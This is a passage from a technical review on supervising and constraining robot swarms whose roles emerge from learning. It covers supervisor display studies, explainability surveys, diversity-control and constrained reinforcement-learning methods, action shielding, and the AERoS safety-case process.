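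A summary can even make a harmful change of roles look like an improvement. Take the earlier team of two droppers and two collectors, in which each robot handles two items a minute, and suppose the cache holds 60 items. If one dropper becomes a collector, deliveries rise from four items a minute to six, but the cache shrinks by four items a minute. The supervisor sees better results for 15 minutes. Then the cache runs out, and deliveries fall to two a minute unless a robot goes back to dropping.

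A heat map might reveal this change, because droppers and collectors work in different places. It would not distinguish patient stick-pullers from impatient ones, because both search the same arena. If a dropper and a collector swapped jobs, the heat map, the deliveries and the number of robots in each role could all stay the same. The swap would matter if, for example, the new collector had a worn gripper.

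### An experiment with 800 drones

*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) contains the most detailed comparison of displays. Each participant supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Like bees looking for a new hive, each group had to find the best site within 500 metres, move there, and then repeat the process from its new base. Every drone was in one of four programmed states: exploring, favouring a site, committed to a site, or moving to it. The supervisor could tell a group to investigate or abandon a site, and could order a move once 30% of the group supported the site.

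One display showed every drone on a map, coloured by its state. The other, more abstract display showed each group as a rectangle with a quadrant for each state, and each quadrant grew brighter as more drones entered its state. In both displays, people could open windows with the exact numbers.

Roundtree and colleagues also compared two models for controlling the drones. With the first, a group of drones could reach a decision by itself, and the model corrected for the advantage that nearby sites would otherwise have. With the second, the drones found and assessed sites, but the supervisor had to build support for one and make the final choice.

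The analysis covered 56 people, 28 for each display, and everyone used both models. About once a minute, the researchers asked them a question, such as which groups were investigating a certain site or whether support for that site would decrease.

| Average result | Every drone, group decides | Abstract, group decides | Every drone, supervisor decides | Abstract, supervisor decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
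| All questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% | 68% | 87% |
| Questions about the future answered correctly | 65% | 90% | 52% | 77% |
| Decisions for the best site | 75% | 88% | 75% | 93% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 62 | 57 | 60 | 51 |

People with the abstract display answered more questions correctly and chose better sites, and these differences were statistically significant with both models. The difference in overall workload was significant only when the supervisor made the decisions.

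The display may not explain all of this. The two groups of participants came from different universities, and those with the abstract display also used a third model, which gave them extra practice.

The exact numbers probably helped too. Sixteen of the 24 questions depended on figures in the pop-up windows, and people with the abstract display kept the site windows open for more than a quarter of their decision time. When the groups decided for themselves, these people also reported higher mental demand than those who saw every drone. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that state changes may have been hard to see, so people had to open windows to work out what was happening. A supervisor of emergent roles would face the same difficulty if a display showed the number of robots in each role only as a shade of colour.

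Roundtree and colleagues also suggest that hiding the individual drones may have reduced stress because people could not easily see how fast the groups were changing. Low stress is therefore weak evidence that a display shows people enough. No combination of model and display was best on every measure. For example, people with the abstract display abandoned the best site more often when the groups decided for themselves.

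### What experts would ask a swarm

In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) surveyed 26 swarm experts online about what they would want to know when something goes wrong. Most were researchers or doctoral students, and nearly a quarter came from industry. They read about two failures by drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one, the swarm suddenly stopped on its way, and in the other it missed a casualty. The experts suggested explanations for each failure and wrote down the questions they would ask to investigate it.

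| Subject | Explanations | Questions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between robots | 24 | 18 | What percentage of the robots agree? |
| Route | 22 | 14 | Where is the swarm now? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurate is the information the robots exchange? |
| Allocation of tasks | 14 | 8 | Why does this group have this task? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What can the sensors not detect? |
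| Design of the system | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? |

The numbers are counts of mentions, and they partly reflect the two cases. A missed casualty naturally leads people to ask whether the robots agreed about what they had seen. In a survey about a warehouse swarm whose deliveries had dropped, respondents might have mentioned task allocation most often.

Questions about allocation are the most similar to questions about roles. Some experts wanted to know why one group was better for a task than another, or what would happen if a group did a different task. Their own explanations often assumed a plan, such as a schedule that had assigned too few robots. A swarm with emergent roles has no schedule, so its developers would need evidence from tests like removing a collector or filling the cache by hand to answer truthfully.

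Another expert asked for the swarm's response threshold function. The leafcutter robots have no such threshold, so software that always answered this question would have to output a made-up one.

The experts described three obstacles to good explanations. Reading an explanation takes time, which can delay the supervisor's response in an emergency. Larger swarms produce more information, most of it irrelevant to any one question. And an explanation may be false because messages arrive late or not at all, so it describes what the swarm was doing a minute ago.

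Filtering can make the amount of information more manageable. Naiseh and colleagues describe an experiment by Mualla and colleagues in which some participants received no explanations, some received one from every robot, and others received a filtered selection. People preferred the filtered version, which led to more trust and better understanding. But a filter that drops anything unusual about a single robot could drop the first sign of a change in roles.

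Potential users of a swarm may have different priorities from the experts. *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* reports discussions with 37 potential users in fire and rescue, storage, and bridge inspection. Participants from bridge inspection and from fire and rescue wanted swarms to gather information for human decisions. Participants in all three fields wanted to keep some decisions for themselves.

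### Whether supervisors know what they think they know

Testing supervisors is a better way to find out whether they understood the swarm than asking them. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) had 31 people help 20 simulated robots find a target. Participants used a tablet to mark dangerous areas and push robots in a chosen direction. Twice in each five-minute task, the researchers hid the screen and asked 14 questions about where the robots were, what was happening and what would happen next. Participants also rated their own awareness after each task.

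In the second round of tasks, people who answered more questions correctly tended to finish with their robots closer to the target. The correlation between score and distance was −0.61. Self-rated awareness did not correlate significantly with distance. The researchers chose to analyse the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, so the true relationship may be weaker. The correlation also does not show that better awareness caused better results, since some people may have been better at both the questions and the task.

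The two measures of awareness had a correlation of −0.51, which means that people who knew more tended to rate their awareness lower. Wattearachchi and colleagues interpret the correlation as agreement, but unless the minus sign is a mistake, the self-ratings were misleading here.

*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* summarises an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated drone swarm. People relied on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability, but they more often correctly declined to follow it when their trust came from seeing how it worked. A supervisor may therefore trust a swarm that has worked well for months, yet be unprepared when its robots change roles.

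Other recent work leaves the question of roles open. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a test of four interfaces with 18 volunteers, measuring workload, usability, heart rate and skin response. The system also shows a mission's progress as a diagram of stages. This suits missions whose stages the designers have defined, but emergent roles may not match any of those stages.

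*Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* (Nalepka, Patil and colleagues, 2025), in the *Philosophical Transactions A* issue, reviews how pairs and teams of four people divide the work of controlling evasive simulated agents. The division of labour it describes is among the people, not the agents. Abbass and Mostaghim still list what to show people as an open question. They add that most experiments use simulated swarms with simple kinds of autonomy, and that the findings may not carry over to more complex kinds.

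### Explanations someone can act on

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of using drone swarms in disasters, separates three properties that people often run together:

- *Transparency* means that people can get a workable grasp of how the system turns its data into decisions. A supervisor of the leafcutter robots would know, for example, that the display labels a robot a collector after it has carried three items from the cache.
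- *Traceability* means that someone can reconstruct afterwards what happened and why. An investigator could find out when robot 3 left the source and how full the cache was at the time.
- *Explainability* means that people receive reasons suited to their role when they need them. The supervisor would learn during the run that robot 3 is still collecting because it keeps finding items.

A system can have one of these without the others. Complete logs make a swarm traceable, but they are little use to someone who has 30 seconds to decide. An on-screen explanation can be clear and still leave an investigator nothing to check.

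Longo also warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which a dashboard can meet a formal requirement for explanations although the people reading it cannot check, challenge or correct anything. A supervisor who learns that too many robots have become collectors, but has no way to respond, cannot exercise oversight. The explanation may even do harm, because after a failure the organisation can blame the supervisor, who saw the warning. Longo's review is a critical reading of the literature and does not measure how often this happens.

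Researchers can test whether an explanation supports decisions by asking people to apply it to a new case. In the user study in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), participants saw a robot team's plan and an explanation of why an alternative plan would fail. They then judged whether a third plan was feasible. A supervisor who wants to reassign robots has to make this kind of judgement. However, the researchers prepared the alternatives in advance, so participants did not ask their own questions.

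### A display for emergent roles

These findings suggest a display with four main parts.

The supervisors' display could first show the number of robots in each role. The software would assign roles from recent actions, using the labels and time windows chosen for the audit. Robots that fit no role, or that have stopped reporting, need a category of their own. If the display kept showing a silent robot's last known role, the team could look balanced even after one of its droppers had broken down.

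The second is the normal range for each number. Suppose that each of 20 robots is equally likely to be dropping or collecting, independently of the others. The number of droppers will then be between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time. A display that checks once a minute will still find the number outside this range about 20 times in an eight-hour shift when nothing is wrong. It should therefore alert the operator only after the number has stayed outside the range for some time.

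Real robots affect each other's roles, so the range should come from recorded runs that the operator considers acceptable. It should also depend on the number of robots working and the stage of the run. For example, the leafcutter robots all begin at the source, so an alarm about missing collectors in the first few minutes would be useless.

The third part is the time since each robot last switched roles, which would reveal the swap that leaves the totals unchanged. It should include a count of recent switches, because a robot that switched ten seconds ago may have switched once all day or twenty times in the past hour. Frequent switching can be a fault, as it was for the two real robots in the narrow corridor.

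The fourth is an alarm that the supervisor can act on. In the example with 60 items in the cache, an alarm after nine minutes could show that only one robot, instead of the usual two, is dropping items and that the cache will be empty in about six minutes. The supervisor might then send a robot back to the source, if the system allows it, or warn the people waiting for the goods.

The display should confirm an operator's command and show how long it usually takes to have an effect. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that some participants repeated the command to abandon a site because the display still showed drones supporting it.

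| Part of the display | Tested with people | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots in each role | Roundtree and colleagues showed people the number of drones in each programmed state, as part of a larger display | Numbers for learned roles would help in the same way |
| Normal range | Not in the swarm experiments above | Supervisors would notice harmful changes sooner |
| Time since the last switch | Not in the swarm experiments above | Supervisors would notice swaps and unstable roles |
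| Alarm tied to an action | Not for changes of role; people did give commands to simulated swarms | Supervisors would respond faster and more suitably |

No study found so far tests supervisors of a running swarm on roles that emerged from learning. The closest are the surveys by Boggess and colleagues, but their participants did not have to notice a change as it happened or decide whether to intervene.

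An operator could run a small test before relying on a role display. Supervisors would watch recorded runs, some of which contain a change of roles that reduces output only later. One group would see only the totals, another every robot, and a third the role display. The test would measure how soon people notice the change, how often they report one that did not happen, and whether they choose a suitable action. Some runs must contain no change, because otherwise a display that makes people suspicious of everything would appear to work well.

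## Limiting or steering the roles a swarm forms

To change or reduce a swarm's division of labour, an operator can change the reward before training, limit how much the controllers differ, build in roles that people can interpret, or constrain what the team does as a whole. Changing the reward can increase or decrease the reward for a role, but it doesn't guarantee that the robots will adopt or avoid that role. Once the swarm is running, a software filter can block particular actions, provided its model of the robots is accurate.

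### Changing what a role earns

The reward is usually the easiest thing to change. Giving more weight to the worst-served task moves the reward towards the shapes that favour roles under the curvature theorems. Penalising robots for the delays they cause, as the corrected collision reward is meant to do, reduces what they gain by pushing through.

An operator can also penalise the swarm for leaving a job undone. Suppose a robot earns 2 points a minute for collecting items and nothing for guarding a door. If the team loses 1 point for each minute the door is unguarded, it scores higher without a guard. If it loses 3 points, it scores higher with one, though training may still fail to find that arrangement. If the items later become worth 4 points a minute and the developer retrains the swarm, the team again scores higher without a guard. The operator therefore has to revise the penalty whenever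 the value of the other work changes.

*Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares a penalty for overcrowding with a hard limit on how tightly a simulated swarm may bunch together. Only the hard limit kept the swarm within the safe range for the whole run.

Some developers give robots an extra reward for behaving differently from each other. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) object in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward changes the team's training objective and may need retuning for every task. The reward also doesn't determine how different the robots become.

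### Capping how far controllers differ

Their alternative, Diversity Control (DiCo), leaves the reward alone and builds the limit into the controllers. It is the method that held the soccer teams at chosen levels of SND. Each robot's output is the sum of a shared part and a rescaled individual part:

π_i(o) = π_h(o) + (SND_target / SND_raw) × δ_i(o)

Here π_h is a network that all the robots share, δ_i is robot i's own deviation from it, and SND_raw is the diversity of the deviations before rescaling.

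Suppose two robots' shared output is a speed of 0.4, and their deviations are +0.3 and −0.3. Without rescaling, they would choose 0.7 and 0.1, which are 0.6 apart. To reach a target distance of 0.2, the method multiplies each deviation by 0.2/0.6, or one third, so the outputs become 0.5 and 0.3. A target of zero leaves both at 0.4, as if they had a single controller. The general proof uses the same arithmetic. Subtracting one robot's output from another's cancels the shared part, and the scaling factor multiplies every distance between robots, so the average distance equals the target.

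Because the target is an average across situations, training can make robots differ greatly in some situations and little in others. Two robots that act identically in nine situations out of ten and have a behavioural distance of 2 in the tenth have an SND of 0.2. Bettini and colleagues trained two simulated robots with different goals and found that they differed most in the area between the goals, where they had to head in opposite directions. With a target of zero, both robots stopped halfway between the goals.

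A cap also does little to restrain a lone specialist in a large swarm. If all the other robots behave identically, a target of 0.2 lets the specialist differ from them by up to 0.5 in a team of five and by up to 10 in a swarm of 100.

DiCo can enforce a maximum or a minimum instead of an exact value, by rescaling only when the diversity falls outside the allowed range. Robots can still fall short of a minimum if their outputs exceed the motors' range. With a minimum of 1.2, the two robots above would output 1.0 and −0.2. If the motors accept only values from 0 to 1, the second becomes 0 and the real distance is 1.0. Bettini and colleagues add a training penalty for outputs outside the motors' range to discourage this. A maximum avoids this problem because cutting outputs to fit the motors' range can only bring them closer together.

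The scaling factor is set from observations collected during training and then stays fixed. In a new building the robots will make different observations, so their SND may drift from the target. An auditor should recalculate the SND from logs recorded on site.

### Finding the right level

The best diversity target depends on the task. When four simulated robots had to reach four food items, they did worst with a target of zero, and all went to one item at a time. When the robots were free to differ, two sometimes went to the same item. A target of 6 produced the best policy, and did so sooner. In a task where robots pushed a package together, forcing them to be less diverse than they would otherwise have become improved training.

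Bettini and colleagues outline a loop that retrains the team at one target after another until it reaches a chosen score, such as a success rate when robots fail. Each step requires several full training runs.

Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the target within a single run. Their method, Adaptive Diversity Control (ADiCo), borrows an old engineering technique that nudges a setting and watches the result:

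1. Shift the target slightly up or down, following a sine wave.
2. Train the team at that target for 60,000 time steps.
3. Test it in 200 episodes and record the average return.
4. If returns tend to rise when the target goes up, raise the value around which it oscillates. If they tend to fall, lower it.

A full run has 200 of these cycles. With three simulated robots, the method settled at an SND of about 1.2 to 1.3 when there were three goals, 0.8 when there were two, and close to zero when there was one. For three goals, it reached the same range whether it started at 0, 0.5 or 1.0. When the robots had to balance a load on a platform, the method kept diversity low for all three load weights tested. Teams without a target became more diverse in this task while their reward declined, and their performance collapsed with the heaviest load.

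Across these six cases, ADiCo did as well as or better than the best of nine fixed targets, each of which needed separate training. For three goals, the best fixed target was 1.0, yet the adaptive teams finished sooner. The fixed targets also included 1.3, so the advantage may come from changing the target during training rather than from its final value.

ADiCo adjusts diversity to increase reward, so it will raise diversity if an unwanted role earns more reward. An operator can prevent this by capping the diversity range it searches. Patel and Jerath also point out that it can stop at a local optimum, that it sets one diversity level for the whole team, and that it works only during training.

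### What a diversity limit leaves open

A diversity limit fixes the amount of difference but not its content. In the example with speeds, either robot could be the faster one.

A target of zero also doesn't stop robots from dividing the work, as the leafcutter robots show. In *CRAFT* (2025), two real four-legged robots had the same policy parameters, yet one waited while the other went through a gate. This is only traffic behaviour, but it arises in the same way. The robots were different models, so the researchers scaled each one's speed commands differently after the policy produced them. An auditor who compared only the policies would miss that difference. To stop identical controllers from splitting a job, an operator has to change what the robots sense, change the site, or limit the team's behaviour directly.

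DiCo also ties each deviation permanently to one robot, which suits fixed roles better than roles that move between robots. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) proposes Neural Manifold Diversity (NMD), which uses the same distances as SND but compares all the behaviours a team draws on, whichever robot uses them. The paper shows that a team can score as uniform on SND even though its behaviour is diverse throughout a run.

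NMD has the same weakness for auditing as the repetition index D. It can be high even if all the robots change jobs together and never divide the work.

### Building in roles that people can read

Another approach is to have each controller compute an explicit role and act on it, so that the role appears in the logs. An early example is ROMA, a 2020 method by Wang and colleagues that gives each agent a role code. ROMA adds two terms to training. The first makes an agent's code predictable from its recent behaviour, which stops the code from changing at every step. The second pushes any two agents either to have similar codes or to behave differently. Each code has only three numbers, so an auditor can plot it directly.

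In a simulated battle with three types of unit, the learned dissimilarity between agents' behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.96 for units of different types and 0.08 for units of the same type. Without the two training terms, the team never won on that map. One of those terms itself pushes the dissimilarities apart, and the designers already knew the types, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.08 is weak evidence that the codes would separate jobs among identical robots.

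*R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025), a successor to ROMA, addresses one of its weaknesses, which is that roles based on past observations can coincide when they should differ. For example, two drones that have seen the same things may take the same role and fly to the same fire. R3DM adds a reward for roles that a learned model predicts will lead to different futures. This raised win rates in StarCraft battles by up to 20%.

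The designer still has to choose the number of roles. When Goel and colleagues tried two to eight roles, the final results were statistically indistinguishable, although learning was fastest with three. An auditor should therefore not treat the number of roles in such a system as a finding about the task.

*CORD* (2025) argues that ROMA and a related method learn roles that suit only a fixed team. Its own method is meant to assign roles that work with unfamiliar teammates, which matters to an operator who replaces robots one at a time.

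Numbered roles are the easiest to audit. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a study of simulated air combat, a high-level policy assigns each aircraft one of a fixed number of roles for a set period. This keeps behaviour steady and gives teammates time to anticipate it, but it delays the replacement of an aircraft that fails. If a swarm reassigns roles once a minute and a robot fails at a random moment, its job stays undone for half a minute on average.

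Büchi and colleagues instead reassign behaviours after events such as a door opening or a robot dropping out. A central network makes small changes to each robot's copy of a shared policy, and these changes stay in place until the next event. Their pressure-plate puzzle resembles that of Sebastián and colleagues, but an ordinary shared policy was not enough to solve it. Of the methods compared, only event-based reassignment succeeded. When the researchers switched off the reassignment, the last robot stayed stuck behind the door.

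An auditor can use the event list to see when roles can change. However, the designers have to write that list, and this version is not fully decentralised because the network needs every robot's observations.

A role that an operator can read is useful only if it affects what the robot does. *MAAP* (2026) describes robots that manipulate objects together and infer their roles as the task progresses. In a microwave task, the full system succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 14% when the roles no longer had separate output layers and 47% for a standard controller with the same camera views. Most of the benefit was in that one task. On real hardware, the inferred roles also changed with the phase of the task, but the paper states that one run does not establish how accurate they are. An auditor can test such a system by overwriting a robot's role and seeing whether its job changes.

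### Limiting what the team does as a whole

Often an operator doesn't mind who does what, as long as the team stays within some limit, such as keeping a passage clear. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps that limit separate from the reward. It looks for the highest expected reward J_R among policies whose expected cost J_C is within a budget d. A common way to do this is to maximise

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

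and to adjust λ, the price of the cost, after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Suppose robots may block the passage for an average of at most 2 minutes per hour, and they currently average 5. With a step size η of 0.1, the next update raises the penalty weight by 0.3, and the weight keeps rising while the average exceeds the limit. The operator sets the limit and training adjusts the weight, so the operator doesn't have to guess a penalty as in the door example. But because the limit applies to an average, it would still allow robots to block the passage for one full hour in every thirty.

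Another problem with teams is deciding which robot to blame. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots pushing a large package past an obstacle. One needs to push sideways while the other two keep driving forward. If all three receive the same blame for a collision, their corrections conflict and the package stops moving.

Their method calculates how strongly each robot's action influenced the team's safety over the whole run, and divides each increase in cost accordingly:

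c_i = N × Δc × z_i / Σ_j z_j

N is the number of robots, Δc is the increase in cost and z_i is the influence of robot i's action. If the cost rises by 0.2 and the influences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the robots receive costs of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06, which still average 0.2.

In simulation with one obstacle, teams trained this way avoided contact in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for an earlier constrained method and 10% for teams trained without a limit. The methods also add up cost differently, so the division of blame may not explain the whole gain. With three obstacles, Zheng and colleagues' teams avoided contact in 17% of runs, slightly below the earlier method's 21%. A constraint in training therefore strongly influences behaviour but does not guarantee that the team will keep to it.

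An operator also needs to check what the cost function measures. This one adds a penalty only when a violation exceeds the worst so far in the run, so once three robots too many have entered a passage, there is no further penalty if they stay.

Another option is to divide a team's cost budget among its robots instead of dividing the blame. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for two four-legged robots carrying an object. An uneven split could create roles, since the robot with the smaller budget has to be more careful.

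For large swarms, researchers can limit how the robots spread out without tracking each one. *Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2024) restricts how fast a safety margin H may shrink:

dH/dt ≥ −α(H)

The function α increases with H and is zero when H is zero. Suppose a loading area may hold at most 40 robots, H is the number of free places, and α(H) is half of H per minute. With 20 places free, H may fall by at most 10 a minute, with 2 free by at most 1, and with none free it may not fall at all. If the swarm starts within the limit and always obeys the rule, it stays within the limit. The rule doesn't specify which robots must stay out.

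### Requiring enough robots for a job

A more direct way to limit roles is to set a minimum and maximum number of robots for each task, as *Energy-Aware Task Allocation for Teams of Multi-mode Robots* (2025) does in the calculation that assigns the work.

*Adaptive Bi-Level Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Learning under Uncertainty* (2025) instead requires a chosen probability that at least one robot completes each task. If each robot succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96% with two robots and 99.2% with three. A jammed door could stop all three at once, so the real probability may be lower.

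In both cases an allocator assigns the roles, so they are not emergent. An operator can combine assigned and emergent roles by assigning only the critical job, such as watching the door, and letting the remaining robots organise themselves.

The right minimum may be hard to know. *Learning and Optimizing the Efficacy of Spatio-Temporal Task Allocation* (2026) observes that earlier methods assume the user can state exactly what each task needs. The right minimum can also change with the size of the swarm. In the simulations of *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025), the best plan sent a larger share of the robots to the harder task as the swarm grew. A rule such as "a third of the robots must patrol" could therefore suit a swarm of 30 robots but not one of 150.

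Where there is a store between two jobs, it may be better to set a minimum for the store than for the number of robots on each job. For example, all four leafcutter robots can collect from a full cache for a while without harm. A rule that the cache must hold at least five items would allow this, while a rule that one robot must always be dropping items would forbid it.

### Blocking actions while the swarm runs

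A shield is software that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any it classes as unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates shielding with a single simulated agent crossing a grid with lava. The software builds a model of the environment, calculates the risk of every action in every situation, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001.

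The shielded agent earned a high reward early in training and broke the safety rule only a few times. An unshielded agent also earned a reasonable reward, but kept breaking the rule throughout training. Even small risks can add up over many decisions. If each of 1,000 decisions carried an independent 0.1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 63%.

Several robots can share one central shield that checks all their actions together, or each robot can have its own. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that separate shields are generally stricter because they have to exclude some safe combinations of actions.

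Two robots are at opposite ends of a passage that has room for one. They cannot communicate, and nothing they can see settles who goes first. A central shield can let either robot enter, as long as the other waits. With separate shields, one robot's shield has to block entry every time, because otherwise both robots might enter at once. If the same robot is always blocked, the shields have created a fixed role that nobody trained. The paper solves this by checking several sets of guarantees between the robots in advance and selecting among them through learning. One set might let the first robot enter, and another the second.

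In the simulated teams of *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), shielding could improve safety while maintaining or even raising task performance, though one of the two shields balanced safety and performance better than the other. A shield only prevents actions, so it can keep two robots from colliding in a doorway but leave them both waiting outside.

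### What constraints cost

A swarm copes better with a full cache or a broken robot when its robots can change roles, and a constraint might remove that flexibility. In the package-pushing experiments of Zheng and colleagues, constraining roles made results clearly worse by one measure and better by another.

| Obstacles | Reached the goal, no limit | Reached the goal, with limit | Reached it without contact, no limit | Reached it without contact, with limit |
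|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 42.2% | 8.8% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

With one obstacle, the limit cut successes by almost half. But nearly nine in ten of the unrestricted team's successes included a collision, so an operator who can't accept collisions would lose very little by imposing the limit. The earlier constrained method reached the goal in only 33.9% of runs, and did so without contact in 7.0% of runs, no better than the unrestricted team.

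The drawback was clearer in a traffic simulation, where six regions controlled how many vehicles they sent through a shared centre. The limit cut the centre's overloaded time to 0.3% of its previous level, but the network completed only 71% as many trips. Two earlier methods controlled the overload equally well, but with them the network completed only 48% and 43% as many trips.

In another test, four robots had to stay within communication range while passing through two gaps. The team trained with the limit reached its destination in 72% of runs, more often than any other team. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the robots staying close together, which reduced collisions with the walls. Even so, the team stayed in range throughout only 55% of runs. All these results come from simple simulations with six training runs per method, and the researchers have not tried their method on real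 robots.

Limits on diversity can also help, as they did in the soccer games and the balancing task. When Büchi and colleagues varied the diversity target by a factor of about 100, their teams' success changed little, so an operator may not need to choose the target precisely.

None of these averages directly measures flexibility, which matters most when something goes wrong. Büchi and colleagues come closest to testing it. They removed a player during a soccer game and, in the puzzle, the first robot to reach the second pressure plate. The teams recovered both times, although training had not included such losses and had held their diversity at a set level. They may have recovered because the researchers' method ties behaviours to events rather than to particular robots.

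This suggests writing constraints about jobs and results instead of individual robots. For example, the swarm can't satisfy "robot 3 must watch the door" if robot 3 fails, but another robot can take over if the constraint is "some robot must watch the door". The constraints in the table follow this principle where they can. They are inferences from the studies above, so an operator should try them in simulation first.

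| Unwanted pattern | Constraint | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Idle robot | A minimum number of completed jobs per robot over a whole shift | Robots make work for themselves, or crowd a space that the idle robot had left free |
| Blocked passage | A budget for blocked time in training, and a central shield that limits how many robots enter | Robots wait outside and nobody goes through |
| Single point of failure | A minimum output after the loss of any one robot, with random removals during training | Lower output in normal runs; one fault could disable both the robot and its replacement |
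| Empty store | A minimum stock level | Robots keep the store full but deliver too little |
| One robot always gives way | A maximum share of the team's waiting time for each robot over a day | Robots take turns at the wrong moments and lose time |

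## Testing and documenting a swarm before and during use

Engineers often collect their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence such as a test log, so a reviewer who doubts a conclusion can trace it back to the test runs. For a swarm like the leafcutter robots, one claim might be that the cache is never empty for more than two minutes.

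*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that the ISO safety standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots, not what arises when many of them interact. The paper proposes a process, also called AERoS, for building a safety case for a swarm's emergent behaviour. The process adapts AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning.

### AERoS, stage by stage

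AERoS has six stages. The example in the paper is a swarm that runs the cloakroom at public events, collecting, storing and returning people's jackets.

| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Hazards; descriptions of the site, the robots and the intended behaviour | Safety requirements for the whole swarm | The requirements cover the hazards, whatever technique produces the behaviour |
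| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements from stage 1 | Measurable limits for normal running, faults and the worst case | Experts and simulations confirm that the limits are suitable |
| 3. Data management | The limits | Rules for test data, test environments, measurements, a log of assumptions | The tests resemble the real site and cover its conditions and faults evenly |
| 4. Modelling the behaviour | The limits, data rules and test environments | A controller, a design log, test results | The swarm does its job, and the design takes account of the limits |
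| 5. Verification | The controller, the limits and test scenarios | A log of results for each limit | The swarm meets the limits |
| 6. Deployment | The verified controller and the descriptions from stage 1 | A log of expected gaps between tests and reality, results of trials in realistic conditions | The complete system still meets the limits |

At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to link claims to evidence. The six completed arguments make up the safety case. Teams can return to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

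Under the limits from stage 2, fewer than 10% of the cloakroom robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. A robot counts as stationary after more than 10 seconds without moving. Robots must stay below 0.25 metres a second within 3 metres of a visitor. If half the swarm loses half its wheel motors, the number of stationary robots must not rise by 10% or more. An auditor could write similar limits for roles, such as a maximum time the cache may stay empty when all the robots work and a longer one when a robot has failed.

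Some of the paper's limits would be very hard to test. One allows less than one collision above 0.5 metres a second per day of normal running. Another allows such collisions to increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If this means 0.1% of the normal rate, the increase would be too small to measure for an event that happens less than once a day. Before accepting a limit, an auditor should estimate how much testing is needed to check it.

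AERoS also does not fully cover learned swarms. Abeywickrama and colleagues exclude learning by individual robots and suggest using AMLAS for it. But AMLAS was written for supervised learning from a fixed dataset, whereas robots trained by reinforcement learning generate their own data as they act. The auditor of a learned swarm should therefore add a training record to stage 4, with the reward, the settings, the number of training runs and the reason for choosing this controller over the others. The AERoS paper does not include a worked example of the whole process, so there is little evidence of how much effort it takes.

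### Testing the cloakroom in four ways

In the later study *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested part of the cloakroom with a formal model, a simple simulation, a detailed physics simulation and real robots. They call this a corroborative approach because each method's results can support or contradict those of the others.

Five robots searched an arena 3.7 metres square for three carriers, the platforms that hold people's belongings, and took them to a strip along one wall. They followed programmed rules, not learned ones, and wandered at random. No robot was allowed into a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time could enter an amber zone around it.

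The researchers ran the simple simulation 1,000 times, the detailed one 10 times and the real robots 5 times, for 200 seconds each time. Robots entered the red zone in both simulations and in the real-robot runs. The averages below show how long the robots spent near the exit.

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
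| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The swarm broke the rule in both the simulations and the real trials, which is good evidence that the swarm needed changing, but the size of the violation differed. If the rule had allowed an average of 60 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in the detailed simulation and failed in the real trials. The real robots used the same code as the detailed simulation, so the difference more likely came from small physical inaccuracies or chance. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention both, but consider it too expensive to run enough physical trials to find out.

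The formal model provides weaker support. The researchers used averages from the two simulations as its inputs, so it would repeat any errors in those simulations.

Building and checking several versions also showed that the simple simulation originally had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, so a robot went straight from picking one up to searching for the next. The designers added the state after feedback from the verification engineers. Without it, an audit of roles would have had no record of which robots were delivering. The analysis also showed that the simulated robots avoided obstacles more often than they worked, which could leave them stuck. The researchers plan to add random time limits to fix this.

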